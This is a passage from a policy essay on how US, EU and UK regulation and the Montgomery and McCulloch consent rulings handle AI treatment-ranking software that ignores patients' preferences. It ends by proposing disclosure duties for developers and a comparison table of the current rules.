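The FDA also recommends that the inputs "not omit material information". The agency probably did not mean patient preferences, because the cancer drug example uses only the patient's diagnosis and demographic details, but a woman's fear of incontinence is surely material to the choice between plans A and B. The FDA does want the software to show what is unknown about the patient, and a developer could follow that advice with one line on the screen: "This ranking does not take account of how the patient feels about incontinence."

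### How the FDA uses patients' preferences

The FDA has separate guidance on patient preference information, meaning evidence of how patients compare the outcomes of different treatments. Under its 2016 guidance, manufacturers can voluntarily submit this evidence when they seek approval. A 2024 draft would extend the use of such evidence over a product's whole life.

Evidence about patient preferences can change a regulator's decision. In 2015 the FDA approved the Maestro system, an implant that treats obesity by blocking nerve signals to the stomach, although its trial had missed the main target for weight loss. The agency also considered a survey it had sponsored, in which some patients said they would accept the risks of such a device for the expected weight loss.

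The FDA used preferences well here because it did not require most patients to want the implant; those who disliked the risk could refuse it. The same reasoning works less well for software that ranks treatments. If a survey found that 30% of patients would accept plan B's lower survival to stay continent, that would be a good reason to keep plan B available, but the software could not determine from the survey whether the next patient is one of them.

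The 2016 guidance also covers only certain routes to market. Most AI devices take a different route, clearance based on substantial equivalence to a product already on sale. If the older product left out quality of life, the comparison gives the manufacturer little reason to include it.

The FDA published guidance on patient-reported outcomes for drugs and other medical products in 2009, and on choosing questionnaires to measure these outcomes in device studies in 2022. A questionnaire should measure something that matters to patients, and the manufacturer should show that it does so reliably. Both documents are non-binding and concern evidence about groups of patients.

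### Disclosure, and a plan to repeal it

American hospitals can currently get some information about how a program works even if it is not a device. The federal health-IT office's HTI-1 rule (ONC, 2024) covers decision-support tools in certified health-record software. According to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026), developers must provide detailed information about predictive tools, including AI, that they supply as part of that software. This information, often called a "model card", includes the tool's purpose, its output, the data behind it, and how the developer tested it for accuracy and fairness. Certification is formally voluntary, but hospitals need certified records software to avoid cuts to their Medicare payments.

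The developer does not have to disclose how the tool weighs one outcome against another. A careful buyer could still learn from the card that a tool predicts only survival, and ask why. The rule also does not cover tools that a hospital buys separately from its records system.

The office has proposed removing the model card requirement completely, along with 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. The proposed rule, HTI-5 (ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2025), appeared on 29 December 2025 and was open for comment until 27 February 2026. In late August 2026 the office still listed it as a proposal, so the existing rule remained in place. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, the office cites a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

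Repealing the model card requirement would take away one of the few documents a hospital could use to discover, before buying software, that it leaves out an outcome. The complaint that model cards are not useful is believable if it means that doctors do not read them between patients, but a hospital choosing software for thousands of patients has more time to read them and more influence over the developer.

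The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published voluntary guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. It covers governance, privacy, data security, monitoring, reports of safety problems, bias and staff training. Under the guidance, hospitals should also tell patients when AI directly affects their care and seek consent where appropriate. A patient whose hospital follows it gets more than the AI Act gives her, but being told that AI was used does not tell her whether it ignored what she cares about.

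A stronger American rule comes from the payment system. Since 2018, Medicare has paid for some implanted heart defibrillators only if the patient and a clinician have first discussed the decision using an evidence-based decision aid. A regulator can therefore require a conversation about preferences for a particular treatment. But the duty falls on the clinician, and the rule does not apply to software that recommended the implant.

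### Safety standards in the United Kingdom

Health software used in the NHS in England must meet two clinical safety standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use the software. The manufacturer and the hospital must each appoint a registered clinician as clinical safety officer, keep a hazard log and write a safety case. Nobody outside has to approve these documents, though NHS buyers usually ask to see them.

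The standards define harm to include psychological trauma as well as injury and death, so a safety officer could list as a harm the distress of a patient who learns too late that she had an alternative. DCB0160 particularly suits this because the hospital knows whether anyone asks about preferences before the software produces its ranking. But neither standard requires the officer to consider preferences, and an officer who logged only wrong doses and lost data could comply.

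The MHRA, the medicines regulator, also regulates medical devices in Great Britain. The current rules, which it is working to replace, derive from EU directives that predate the current EU regulation, and they let manufacturers certify a lot of low-risk software themselves. The MHRA's AI Airlock lets developers test difficult products with the regulator before full approval, and in September 2025 the MHRA set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, with recommendations due in 2026. Neither the Airlock nor the commission can impose duties, but the commission could propose that developers disclose what their software optimises.

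### Montgomery and McCulloch

Nadine Montgomery had diabetes and was expecting a large baby. In women with diabetes, a vaginal birth carried a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck. Her obstetrician did not tell her about this risk. The obstetrician thought serious injury to the baby was very unlikely, and that women who heard about the risk would ask for a caesarean, which she believed was not in their interests. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities.

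In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court decided that an obstetrician should have told a patient about a material risk. A doctor must take reasonable care to ensure that the patient knows about any material risks of the recommended treatment and about any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The court allowed exceptions for emergencies, for patients who do not want to know, and for the rare case where the information would seriously harm the patient's health.

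Before Montgomery, a doctor could usually defend withholding information from a patient by showing that a responsible body of doctors would have done the same. The decision removed this defence for material risks but did not settle who decides which alternatives are reasonable.

In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court ruled that doctors need not mention a treatment they consider unreasonable, as long as a responsible body of medical opinion supports that judgment. Neil McCulloch had died after fluid built up around his heart, and his family argued that his cardiologist should have offered him an anti-inflammatory drug such as ibuprofen. She had not thought it appropriate because he was not in pain when she saw him and the diagnosis was uncertain.

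In the judges' example, a condition has ten possible treatments, and the doctor, with responsible professional support, judges that four are reasonable. She must discuss all four with the patient, including their risks and advantages, and not just the one she prefers, but she need not discuss the other six.

### A ranking that hides a reasonable alternative

Suppose software ranks the ten treatments by survival and shows the doctor only the top one. She recommends it and never mentions the other three reasonable treatments.

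If almost every specialist would consider those three reasonable, the doctor has probably failed in her duty. She cannot defend herself by saying they were not on the screen, because a competent specialist would have known about them. Her reason for leaving them out is also close to the obstetrician's in Montgomery, since in both cases somebody else had decided in advance which outcome should matter most to the patient.

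The answer is less clear if specialists disagree. Suppose plan B is one of the three, but some responsible doctors would not offer it. A doctor who considered plan B and rejected it would be protected under McCulloch. A doctor who never considered it could claim the same professional support, but the patient could reply that the judges were protecting clinical judgement and that no doctor had exercised any. Neither case involved software, so the judgments do not settle this.

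Widespread use of the same software could make it harder for patients to challenge a doctor who didn't offer them a treatment. If most specialists stop offering a treatment because their software never lists it, a doctor who omits it will have many colleagues to support her. Courts can reject a professional practice that has no logical basis, and the software's omission is a poor reason not to offer a treatment. But the patient would have to find an expert willing to argue this against common practice.

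An alternative may also exist only if somebody asks the software to calculate it. In the radiotherapy example, plan X carried a lower risk of trouble swallowing than plan Y but a higher risk of dry mouth (35% against 20%). If the optimiser produced only plan X, the doctor could not have described plan Y in detail, but she could have told the patient that other trade-offs were possible. The duty set out by the court covers variants of a treatment, but it is hard to predict how much judges would expect her to do.

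A patient who proves that her doctor should have told her about an alternative usually also has to show that she would have chosen it and probably avoided the injury. A woman who became incontinent under plan A could fairly easily show that she would probably have avoided it under plan B. If everyone who would become incontinent under plan B would also do so under plan A, only 8 of plan A's 40 cases per 100 patients (20%) would have happened anyway. For dry mouth, the same assumption gives 20 of 35 (57%). A patient who got a dry mouth under plan X would probably have had one under plan Y too, so her claim could fail even though the software had nearly doubled her risk.

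Consent law also helps patients only after something has gone wrong, and those who never learn that another treatment plan existed are unlikely to sue.

### Should the duty stay with the doctor?

The texts support the hypothesis that regulators accept quality of life as evidence of average benefit but do not require an individual's preferences as an input. Regulators often do not require evidence about quality of life either, so a manufacturer can win approval with survival data alone.

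US and EU legislators have assumed that somebody else will deal with the patient's wishes, partly for legal reasons. The FDA regulates products and has no general power over how doctors practise. The EU treaties leave the delivery of medical care to member states, so a European device law could not easily change the rules on consent.

There is also a good practical argument for leaving the duty to clinicians. A patient's goals can depend on the date of a birth, a fear she mentions only at the end of the appointment, or something she has just learned about the treatment. A clinician can ask what she means and notice when she changes her mind. A law requiring every program to record preferences would also cover thousands of tools for which preferences hardly matter, such as those that warn about dangerous drug combinations. Developers would add a compulsory box, and busy staff would fill it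 in as a formality.

A clinician can discuss only the options she knows about. Once an optimiser has traded one side effect against another in a single plan, she may not be able to tell that there was a choice. The FDA recognises in its guidance that people rely too much on automated suggestions, especially under time pressure. A developer who leaves out continence affects every patient whose doctor uses the product, many more than one doctor who forgets to ask about it. The developer can also fix the problem far more cheaply. If clinicians carry the whole duty, they take the blame for a design decision they could not see, which is the liability problem Lawton and colleagues describe.

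I would go beyond either position's preferred rule and make each party responsible for the part it controls. The clinician should remain responsible for finding out what the patient wants. For preference-sensitive decisions, the developer should have to disclose what the software maximises, show the reasonable alternatives with their predicted outcomes, and have the software either accept a preference or leave the options unranked. These duties are much less demanding than a universal preference field, and most of them resemble what the FDA already recommends for software whose developers want to avoid device regulation. They would need to be binding and to cover devices as well.

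The table compares the current rules, as of October 2026.

| Instrument | Quality of life or preferences | Binding? | Who checks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Accepts quality of life as a benefit; no preference input | Yes | Notified bodies and national authorities | In force; revision proposed |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Covers fundamental rights, which may include consent; no preference input | Yes, once they apply | Notified bodies and national authorities | Apply to devices from 2 August 2028 |
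| US decision-support exclusion and FDA guidance | Allows preferences as an input | Statute yes, guidance no | Developer first; FDA if the software is a device | Guidance revised January 2026 |
| FDA guidance on preference information and patient-reported outcomes | Accepts both as evidence about groups | No | FDA, when a manufacturer submits the evidence | In use; 2024 draft on preference information |
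| US health-IT rule HTI-1 | Requires model cards, but not the weights on outcomes | Yes, for certified software | Certification bodies and the health-IT office | In force; repeal of model cards proposed |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI guidance | Tell patients about AI that directly affects their care | No | Hospitals themselves | Published September 2025 |
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Harm includes psychological trauma; no preference input | Yes, in the NHS in England | Clinical safety officers; NHS buyers | In force |
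| MHRA Airlock and National Commission | No duty | No | – | Testing and advisory work |
| Montgomery and McCulloch | Doctor must discuss material risks and reasonable alternatives | Yes, on doctors | Courts, after a claim | Current UK law |
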